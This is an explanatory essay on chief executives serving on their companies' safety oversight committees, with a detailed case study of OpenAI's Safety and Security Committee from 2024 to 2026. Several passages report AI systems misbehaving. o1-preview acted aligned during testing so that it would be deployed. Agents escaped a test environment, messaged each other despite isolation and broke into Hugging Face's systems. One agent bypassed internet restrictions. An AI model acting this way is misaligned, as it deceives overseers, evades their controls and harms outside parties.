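# Chief executives on their own companies' safety oversight committees

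## What a safety committee does and when its members are independent

A safety oversight committee checks a company's decisions about safety, such as whether a new product is ready for release. In some companies the chief executive is a member, so someone who wants to release the product helps judge whether it is safe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sat on its Safety and Security Committee from May 2024, when the company announced it (OpenAI, 2024), until that September. How much such a seat matters depends partly on the committee's powers and on how much a chief executive can influence its decisions without being a member.

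### Boards, board committees and management committees

A company's board of directors sits above its chief executive. Many large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Directors act by majority vote. Some may be executive directors, who also have a job running the company, and the chief executive is often one of them. An independent director has no job at the company and no tie to it that the applicable rule forbids. These rules differ, which causes much of the difficulty in deciding whether a director is independent.

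Boards meet only occasionally, so they delegate some of their work to committees. OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a page of an online law textbook, explains that in Delaware a board committee consists of directors, and the board can delegate almost all of its authority to it. A committee cannot, for instance, change the company's bylaws or approve a step that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A board could therefore lawfully give a safety committee the power to stop a release, or only the right to offer an opinion.

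A safety committee's charter, a written statement of its purpose and duties, usually determines what the committee can do. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have charters for their audit, executive pay and director nomination committees (NYSE, 2026). Each charter must provide for a yearly evaluation of the committee's performance, and those for pay and nominations should also cover how members join and leave and how the committee reports to the board. The exchange does not require a safety committee. A company that sets one up can largely decide what its charter says, so two committees with the same name can have very different powers.

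A management committee is a group of executives and staff that makes or recommends decisions and answers to the chief executive. OpenAI has one, the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks of new models and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, the chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms. He or his designee also makes the final decision on each release, and can do so without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board, can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

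These terms may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred to them for details of how the company governs releases. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the policy, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The two layers remained in November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described possible review with the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by the board's committee.

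### Why companies separate proposing from approving

The standard account of why managers should not approve their own plans comes from the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divide decision-making into four steps: proposing plans (initiation), choosing which ones go ahead (ratification), carrying those out (implementation), and measuring the performance of the people involved and rewarding them accordingly (monitoring). The same people usually handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call decision management. They call ratification and monitoring decision control.

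Fama and Jensen separate making decisions from approving and monitoring them because the people who decide may not bear the losses. The owner of a corner shop loses his own money when he decides badly, so nobody else needs to monitor him. The managers of a large company mostly lose the money of what Fama and Jensen call the residual claimants, in practice the shareholders, who receive whatever is left after the company has made its promised payments to everyone else. Managers who do not bear a major share of the consequences are more likely to act against the shareholders' interests unless someone else approves and monitors their decisions. Auditors apply the same idea to clerks when they say that the one who sends out the bills should not also record the payments.

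On this account, a chief executive who proposes a release and then votes on its safety takes part in both management and control. But Fama and Jensen rule out one person holding exclusive rights to manage and control the same decision, and one vote among five does not give the chief executive exclusive control. They expect several top managers to sit on the board of a large company, because managers know things about the business that outsiders do not, and because each can tell the board how the others are doing. Outside directors settle disagreements among the managers and handle tasks in which the interests of managers and shareholders conflict most seriously, such as setting executives' pay.

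Product safety resembles executive pay if the chief executive's bonus or reputation depends on the release date, and it resembles the rest of the business if only people inside the company understand the hazard well enough to judge it. Both can be true of the same product, so the theory alone does not settle who should sit on the committee.

Fama and Jensen wrote about shareholders' wealth, but an unsafe product can hurt people who own no shares. This strengthens the case for a check, since even an owner who held every share in his company would not bear the harm to strangers. It also makes the usual checks less reassuring. In Fama and Jensen's account, the threat of a takeover backs up the outside directors. If the board fails the shareholders, rival managers can buy the company or win its shareholders' votes. But a release that endangers the public may not hurt the share price until the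 damage is done, and until then no buyer has a reason to step in.

### One release decision, with the chief executive in four positions

A hypothetical company has built an AI system to run other firms' office software. In three of the safety staff's 200 trial runs, the system deleted customer records without permission. A fix would take six weeks. The chief executive wants to release the product on Monday, but a five-member board committee must approve the release first.

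Suppose the chief executive is one of five voting members, and the other four are evenly split between releasing the product now and waiting for the fix. His vote approves the release, three to two. If an outside director who shared the doubts held his seat, the company would wait. His vote would change nothing if the other four agreed, so his seat has the largest direct effect when the case is close. Low attendance can increase that effect. Under the Delaware Code, unless the company's own rules differ, a committee can meet with a majority of its members and decide by a majority of those present. If only three of the five attend, the chief executive and one ally can approve the release. His presence may also matter before the vote, because the safety staff have to describe their three failures in front of someone who can fire them.

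Suppose instead that the chief executive has no vote, his seat goes to the outside director who shares the doubts, and he attends only to brief the committee. He accurately reports that the system behaved properly in 98.5 per cent of trials, but does not mention what happened in the rest. All five directors vote for release, including the three who would have waited had they known. Such a briefing role is quite normal. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, which announced that its committee would become independent, provides for company leadership to brief the members on the safety evaluations of major releases.

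Delaware law gives directors little legal reason to investigate further, because it fully protects those who rely in good faith on what a company's officers tell them. The remedy is a source of information other than the officers. Fama and Jensen expect a board to ask lower-level managers how the top managers perform, and in the example a ten-minute talk with the testers would have been enough. The NYSE lets a pay committee hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and a safety committee's charter could give it the same right.

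The chief executive may instead be the person whose decisions the committee reviews. In that case he approves the release himself, and the product goes out on Monday. The committee meets on Thursday, hears the full results and asks the board to withdraw the product. By then forty customers have installed it and one has lost its records. With the same information, the same five directors would have stopped the release if it had needed their approval beforehand. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive has taken over ratification and left the committee with monitoring. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work similarly. The chief executive or his designee decides whether to go ahead, and the framework does not list the committee's approval as a condition of release. The right to reverse a decision is most useful when the committee hears of it early and the release can still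 be undone.

Finally, he might stay off the committee, pass on every test result and need its approval before Monday. But two years earlier he suggested three of its five members, choosing people who share his view that delay harms customers more than an occasional error. The committee hears about the deleted records, weighs them honestly and votes three to two for release, with no pressure from anyone. This influence is the hardest to detect from outside, because everything after the appointments looks as it should.

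The NYSE tries to keep managers from choosing the outside directors by requiring that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee, which proposes new board members. Companies in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, called controlled companies, are exempt. Fama and Jensen, by contrast, argue that when a company's internal controls work well, it is natural for managers to nominate the outside directors, since managers know what expertise the board lacks. That may be right, but it is little help to an outsider trying to find out whether the controls work well.

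A chief executive who resigns from the committee gives up his vote and his place in its discussions, but he can still brief the members, make the decisions they review and suggest their successors, unless the company changes those arrangements too.

### Independence under a rule and independence in fact

When a company says its safety committee is independent, it normally means that the members pass a formal test, or simply that none of them works for the company. The NYSE's test, for example, requires the board to determine that a director has no "material relationship" with the company. It also disqualifies anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and pensions for past service. People who work for a business that trades heavily with the company are disqualified too,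 as are those whose close relatives hold certain posts or receive certain payments. Members of audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, must meet a further legal test.

A serving chief executive can never pass. But a director who passes may still be far from independent in fact.

NYSE's examples of relationships that can be material include banking, consulting, charitable and family ties, but not friendship. The list is open, so a board could count a close friendship with the chief executive against a director. But the board decides, and the chief executive may well sit on it. Another part of the Delaware Code covers deals in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. Its more direct test is whether any relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. Even there, if a listed company's board has found that a director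 meets the exchange's test, a court presumes that he is disinterested in a deal to which he is not a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overturn that presumption. Being nominated by the interested person does not by itself count against the director.

Shares raise a different problem. NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar in itself, because its concern is independence from management. For executive pay this makes good sense: a big shareholder loses money when managers overpay themselves, and has every reason to object. A safety decision can pull the other way. Say a director of the invented company owns shares worth $20 million and expects a six-week delay to knock 5 per cent off the price. He has a million dollars riding on Monday's release. He may dislike the chief executive and owe him nothing, and still not be a neutral judge of whether to wait.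 (An accident would cost him money as well, so shares do not always favour haste. They favour it most when the harm would fall on outsiders, or would come to light late.)

Directors may also rely on management for information. A director with no friends at the company and no shares in it may know nothing about the product except what the chief executive has told him, as in the briefing about the 200 trials. No test of personal ties can detect this, and a strict test may make it worse by excluding people who know the technology because they worked on it. An engineer who left the company two years ago after a quarrel over safety would fail NYSE's test, even though she might be the person the chief executive least wants on the committee.

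Formal tests of independence are still useful because outsiders can check them. An outsider can find out whether a director drew a salary from the company last year, but has almost no way to find out whether he is afraid of annoying the chief executive. The tests rule out the most obvious conflicts. Beyond that, a committee's independence depends on its powers, its sources of information and the character of its members.

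In a related arrangement, called CEO duality, one person is both chief executive and chair of the board. Like a seat on the safety committee, this puts a manager among the people who are supposed to oversee management, and a chair often has a say in what the board discusses and who sits on its committees. But a chief executive can chair the board without sitting on the safety committee, or the reverse, so research on duality applies to safety committees only by analogy.

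## OpenAI's committee in 2024, with and without Sam Altman

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee six months after a public fight over whether its board could oversee Altman. In November 2023 the directors fired him for not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board", Time reported. Employees and investors revolted, and within days he was chief executive again. Three directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. In March 2024, after an outside investigation, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and declared its "full confidence" in him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

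In May 2024 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigned from the company. The two had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control if they became more intelligent than people. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other research.

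The company was also criticised that month for making departing employees choose between giving up their right to criticise it and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them. The terms mattered for safety because former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders how a company makes its safety decisions.

### Six employees among nine members

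The board announced the committee on 28 May, less than ten days after OpenAI dissolved the team. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, who chaired the board; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. Taylor chaired the committee, although Morris wrote that Altman would lead it. The other five members were OpenAI employees. Aleksander Madry ran preparedness, which tested models for severe risks. Lilian Weng ran safety systems, John Schulman alignment science and Matt Knight security, and Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist. Six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, counting Altman and the five employees who worked under him.

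The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes and developing them further. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity official Rob Joyce.

In June, OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to the board and the committee (OpenAI, 2024). In August, it added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI systems robust (OpenAI, 2024). The company then listed Altman as a committee member but referred to the employees only as "technical experts". OpenAI was going through a "leadership shakeup" at the time, according to *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (The Bradford Era, 2024), so some of the five employees may have left.

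| Announced in 2024 | Members | Working for OpenAI | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 9 | 6 | Recommends to the full board |
| 13 June | 10 | 6 | Recommends to the full board |
| 8 August | 11, if all five employees remained | 6, on the same assumption | Makes recommendations |
| 16 September | 4 | 0 | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |

OpenAI did not specify in its announcements which committee members could vote. If every member had a vote, Altman and the employees could have outvoted the outside directors all summer, though by August their majority was only six to five. If only the directors voted, Altman had one vote in four at the start and one in six by August.

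### Self-policing, and the argument for it

The obvious complaint in May was that OpenAI would be policing itself. Morris wrote on the day of the announcement that Altman's role could draw scrutiny, given what Leike had just said. Toner and McCauley objected more broadly in an Economist article that month, which Time quoted. Looking back on the events of November, they argued that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", even when everyone means well. They wanted governments to regulate AI companies, so taking Altman off the committee would not have been enough to meet their objection.

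American senators and former employees also criticised Altman's seat on the committee, according to Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024). However, the statements that Tech.co quotes are about how OpenAI treated safety under Altman, and don't mention the committee. Senator Angus King and four colleagues urged OpenAI in July to keep its public promises on safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, complained that people who worked mainly on safety had less and less influence. OpenAI had anticipated some criticism when it announced the committee, saying that it was proud of its record on safety and that "we welcome a robust debate at this important moment".

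There was a reasonable case for the first design. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes, and the five employees ran many of them. Madry could explain how his team tested a model for dangerous abilities, and Knight knew how the company guarded against theft. The outside directors knew less. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, later testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, according to Piedmont Exedra. Kolter's appointment partly addressed that concern, but he joined more than two months into the review. Until then, a committee of only outside directors would have relied heavily on what management chose to send it.

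The employees could also have corrected Altman if he left something out, but he was their boss and would have been present. They were also reviewing their own work. The head of preparedness is the best person to explain how OpenAI tests for severe risks, but he probably should not decide whether those tests are good enough. A committee with the right to call him in can get his explanation without giving him a seat.

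### The review and the September changes

The 90-day period that began on 28 May ended on 26 August. Three weeks later, on 16 September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) set out the committee's recommendations, which the company was adopting. The first was independent governance. The committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI would also strengthen its security, share more about its safety work, arrange more outside testing and bring its safety rules for launching models into one framework.

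A committee that included Altman recommended a new committee without him. The full board, on which he also sat, reviewed the proposal before the company adopted it. OpenAI did not describe the discussion or any vote. Altman may have suggested the change, accepted it, or opposed it unsuccessfully.

The announcement left Altman off its list of new members and did not mention his departure. Time reported that Altman, Taylor and the company's technical and policy experts were stepping down. According to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, the apparent reason was concern about conflicts of interest. That would explain why Altman and the employees left, but it explains Taylor's departure less well, since he was not an OpenAI executive.

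The employees may also have left the committee for a legal reason. If Delaware's rule that board committees consist of directors applied to OpenAI, the five employees, who were not directors, could help write advice but could hardly stay once the committee exercised some of the board's own authority. The rule would not have forced Altman out, because he was a director. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

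The committee's powers grew in the same announcement. Together with the full board, it would oversee the launch of new models and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It would also approve the new framework for launches and receive regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release.

The phrase "along with the full board" can be read two ways. The committee and the board may each have had the power to delay a release, so that four outside directors could stop a launch Altman wanted. Or they may have had to act together, in which case the committee would have needed support from a board on which Altman still had a vote. A statement from OpenAI (2025) the following February supports the first reading, because it describes the committee's authority to delay a release without mentioning the board. But it is a one-sentence summary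 and may have omitted a requirement that the board agree.

Nobody can tell from this case what Altman's exit achieved by itself, because OpenAI changed both the committee's membership and its powers, and also brought in a chair who knew the technical field. If OpenAI had given the August committee the power to delay releases but kept all eleven members voting, Altman and the five employees could have defeated any motion to delay. If it had removed those six but left the committee with only the right to recommend, the board could have ignored even frank advice from the outside directors. Any improvement may have depended on the combination of changes.

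### Was Altman a member when the committee reviewed o1?

Very close to the change, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in a series trained to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2024) published their system card, its report on safety testing, on 12 September. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed in its September announcement that the committee had reviewed the results of o1's safety tests and the criteria for judging whether the model was fit for launch.

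Altman was very probably still a member at the time of that review. He was on the list of 8 August, and the announcement of 16 September describes the review in the past tense and the new membership in the future tense ("will become"). But the announcement does not name the people who took part, so Altman may have argued for release, kept quiet or stayed away.

According to the system card, METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received o1-preview on 3 September and tested OpenAI's new models until 9 September. If the committee saw METR's finished results, it must have done so between 9 and 16 September, though it could have looked at OpenAI's own results earlier. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the committee finished before the launch.

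OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group rated both models "medium", the highest rating at which OpenAI's policy then allowed a release. METR did not find them more capable than the best public model at acting on their own, but it could not set a confident upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put o1-preview in made-up situations where its instructions pushed it hard towards one goal and it then discovered that its developers wanted another. In some runs, the model picked the developers' option during testing so that they would deploy it. Apollo did not believe that o1-preview could cause a catastrophe this way, but recommended basic monitoring if people used such models for high-stakes work.

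None of this shows that OpenAI should have waited. Sensible reviewers could have disagreed about whether six days gave METR enough time, and one member can affect the outcome when a case is that close. But if the review came before the September changes took effect, the committee could only advise, so Altman's vote could not have decided the outcome. The full board, which also included Altman, reviewed the safety assessment too.

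The full version of o1 came later. OpenAI tested a version dated 5 December for its system card, well after Altman had left the committee, so the September review cannot have covered it.

### What former directors said about Altman's information

After September 2024, Altman no longer helped the committee judge the safety evidence, but he still ran the organisation that supplied it. Several people who had worked with him before November 2023 doubted that he was a reliable source. Some of them testified in 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's non-profit mission.

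Toner testified by video that Altman's firing had no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted her as describing a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He told the court he later backed Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

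McCauley's testimony is the most relevant to the committee. She said that OpenAI's non-profit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that this had broken down by late 2023: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Time describes OpenAI's board as having an independent majority by design. The board also had the power to fire the chief executive, and did so. By McCauley's account, neither the independent majority nor the power to fire him gave the directors information they could trust.

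These statements concern Altman's honesty in general. The most specific evidence about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that in her deposition, she recalled Altman telling her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". In recorded testimony covered by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also complained that Altman told different people opposite things. Her safety board example involves a false statement to an executive, so it does not show that he gave the directors false safety information. It does suggest how they might have received some, since a board may learn about such reviews from the same executives.

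Musk's lawyers similarly alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the facts on which he based his opinion. His testimony is therefore useful only for judging what a board should do if the allegation is true.

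Altman disagreed with how Murati, Sutskever and Toner had described him when Musk's lawyers cross-examined him about their testimony, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. But the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors about safety, because the case was about whether he and OpenAI had betrayed the non-profit mission.

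Under the September arrangements, company leadership would brief the committee, which would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. That could give its members a second source of information if they could meet those representatives without executives present. OpenAI did not specify whether they could.

### Four members from the same board

Tech.co pointed out that the newly "independent" committee was made up of existing OpenAI directors. Altman had left the committee but still served with them on the full board. Two of the four, Nakasone and Kolter, had joined the board after he regained his seat in March. OpenAI has not said what part, if any, he played in choosing them, and an outsider could not tell from the committee's membership. The same was true of the invented company whose chief executive suggested three committee members.

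Whatever they thought of Altman, the four directors who could delay a model for safety reasons also had duties as board members that could conflict with caution. OpenAI needed to impress investors because it was trying to raise money that September at a valuation of up to $150 billion, according to press reports cited by Time.

Kolter, the safety committee's new chair, also had a tie to a firm that had done safety testing for OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment described him as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that works on AI safety and security. The system card for o1-preview and o1-mini lists Gray Swan among the outside organisations that tested the models. The tie may have been harmless, and may even have made him better at the job. Under a test like NYSE's, much would depend on whether money changed hands and how much.

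Some of this objection applies to any board committee, since its members have to come from the board. Unlike an outside panel, directors can take part in firing the chief executive and can usually demand information from the company. An outside panel would have to rely on OpenAI's cooperation unless a law gave it similar rights, which the regulation Toner and McCauley called for could do. Altman had also called for regulation in the past, but in 2024 OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have required AI developers to have safety protocols. More than 30 current and former OpenAI employees supported the bill.

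## OpenAI's committee since October 2025

For a year after Altman left the committee, it had only the powers that OpenAI's board chose to give it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made those powers a condition of letting OpenAI reorganise. They had a say because OpenAI's parent is a charity incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

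The reorganisation turned OpenAI's business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the Group. The Foundation owns only 26 per cent of it, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), but a special class of stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and the power to remove them. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the Group's board cannot abolish it or replace its members.

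### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require measures to reduce a model's risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release". The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are almost identical.

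This matters most for harms that the rules leave out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A chatbot that worsened some users' mental health would probably fall far short of that. Yet Kolter, the committee's chair, listed mental health among its concerns when he spoke to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*.

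The memorandum also helps to settle whether the committee needs the full board's agreement to delay a release, which OpenAI left unclear in September 2024. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and does not mention the board's agreement. The committee's authority comes from a "Unanimous Written Consent" of the board dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. Under Delaware law, a board can act in writing without a meeting only if every director consents, so Altman, who was a director, must have agreed to the committee's new powers.

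The chair must be a Foundation director and cannot sit on the Group's board. Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of that board and its committees as an observer. He receives all the papers the Group's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety. He is therefore much better informed than an outside director who hears only the chief executive's briefings, but management presumably prepares most of those papers too.

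The attorneys general were less strict about directors who serve on both boards. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the Group's board. California required at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Neither set a maximum for shared directors, so if the Foundation's board grew to twenty, eighteen could sit on both. The Delaware Department of Justice applied its condition to the Foundation's board, although Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the safety committee itself.

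Altman is not on the committee, but neither set of published terms bars the chief executive from it. He cannot chair it while he is a director of the Group, but the Foundation's board could give him an ordinary seat, unless the unpublished consent of 2024 forbids it. OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance, but it doesn't need either state's permission.

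On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. This legal rule addresses the problem of the director with a million dollars at stake in Monday's release. The rule is hard to enforce because a director who wants a quick release can sincerely believe that it serves the mission.

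Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's attorney general and was prepared to sue if necessary, according to Delaware Public Media. Under California's memorandum, the Group's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum does not require such meetings with the safety committee.

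### From test results to a release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, the management committee that assesses risks. The group decides whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model is High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts.

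If the group rates the model High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risks.

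The recommendation goes to Altman or his delegate, who can accept or reject it. The Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision, and under the attorneys general's terms it can demand more safeguards or stop the release.

Press accounts differ on who makes the final decision about releases. The committee has "final authority", according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, whereas Stokel-Walker reports that the decision ultimately falls to the chief executive or his delegate. Both can be true in a sense, because OpenAI releases a model only if Altman or his delegate wants to, and the committee can veto a release but cannot order one that they oppose. The memorandum does not address whether the Foundation's full board, on which Altman has a vote, could lift a halt.

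It is less clear whether the committee must approve each release beforehand. The *Preparedness Framework* does not require this, but it predates the reorganisation by six months. California's terms require a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. That could mean that the committee must formally vote on every major model, or only that it can block actions it objects to. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose latest report came from lawyers and policy advocates at two non-profits, complains that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

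Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 and recalled the committee asking for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that it reviews at least some models before release. If so, it works more like the invented committee whose approval the company needed before Monday than the one that met on Thursday.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewrite of the safety framework by mid-November. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 5 November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical" under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, Stokel-Walker still described the old division of roles.

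By November, OpenAI had changed its practice to require a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. But OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group and the committee "may" be involved, without saying how often.

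The committee's say over the rules themselves is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the company presents important changes to the committee "for oversight". The framework does not specify whether the committee can reject them.

### What the committee did in 2026

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified in court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's requests for information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

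This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, though Not For Private Gain notes that details of when and why the committee intervened are missing. It would also help to know how long the delays lasted and whether Altman had wanted to release the models sooner. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management did not mind.

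#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

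OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the breach. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part in the earlier decisions, or whether anyone had told it about the previous escapes.

The power to halt a release was of little use here, because the agents did the damage during testing. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during model development, so it could have demanded better monitoring or a stop to the tests, but only if it had known that something was wrong. OpenAI has admitted that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and for a week after the attack, management itself did not know what had happened. Keeping Altman off the committee does not help it learn about problems that the company itself has missed.

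#### Astra and the autumn delays

The committee's part in OpenAI's biggest release of the year is also unclear. In August OpenAI warned that its new model, Astra, might have Critical cyber abilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it was supposed to stop developing such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, it rated the model Critical under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the release began on 3 September.

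Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance. OpenAI could reply that it paused work and published what it was doing. The committee would have been a natural body to decide whether the new safeguards were good enough, particularly since the written rules had not yet been updated. It may have done so, but Not For Private Gain's account of Astra, written around the time of the release, mentions no decision by the committee.

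Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI confirmed that it had been pausing internal training and holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

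There seems to be no public record of the committee ordering, approving or reviewing either step. That is weak evidence that it did nothing, since its work is confidential and the two earlier requests for delay became public only because Kolter testified in court. Neither step looks like the committee overruling Altman, and a veto makes no difference if management already wants to wait. The harder case is a release that Altman wants and the committee opposes. The two earlier requests may have been such cases, but Kolter's testimony does not make clear whether they were.

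### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also works on alignment. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company.

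His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who does not serve on the Group's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI still lacked a second such director. The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. Whether it meets California's is slightly less clear, because a "current" director might mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Even Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, did not read the condition that way.

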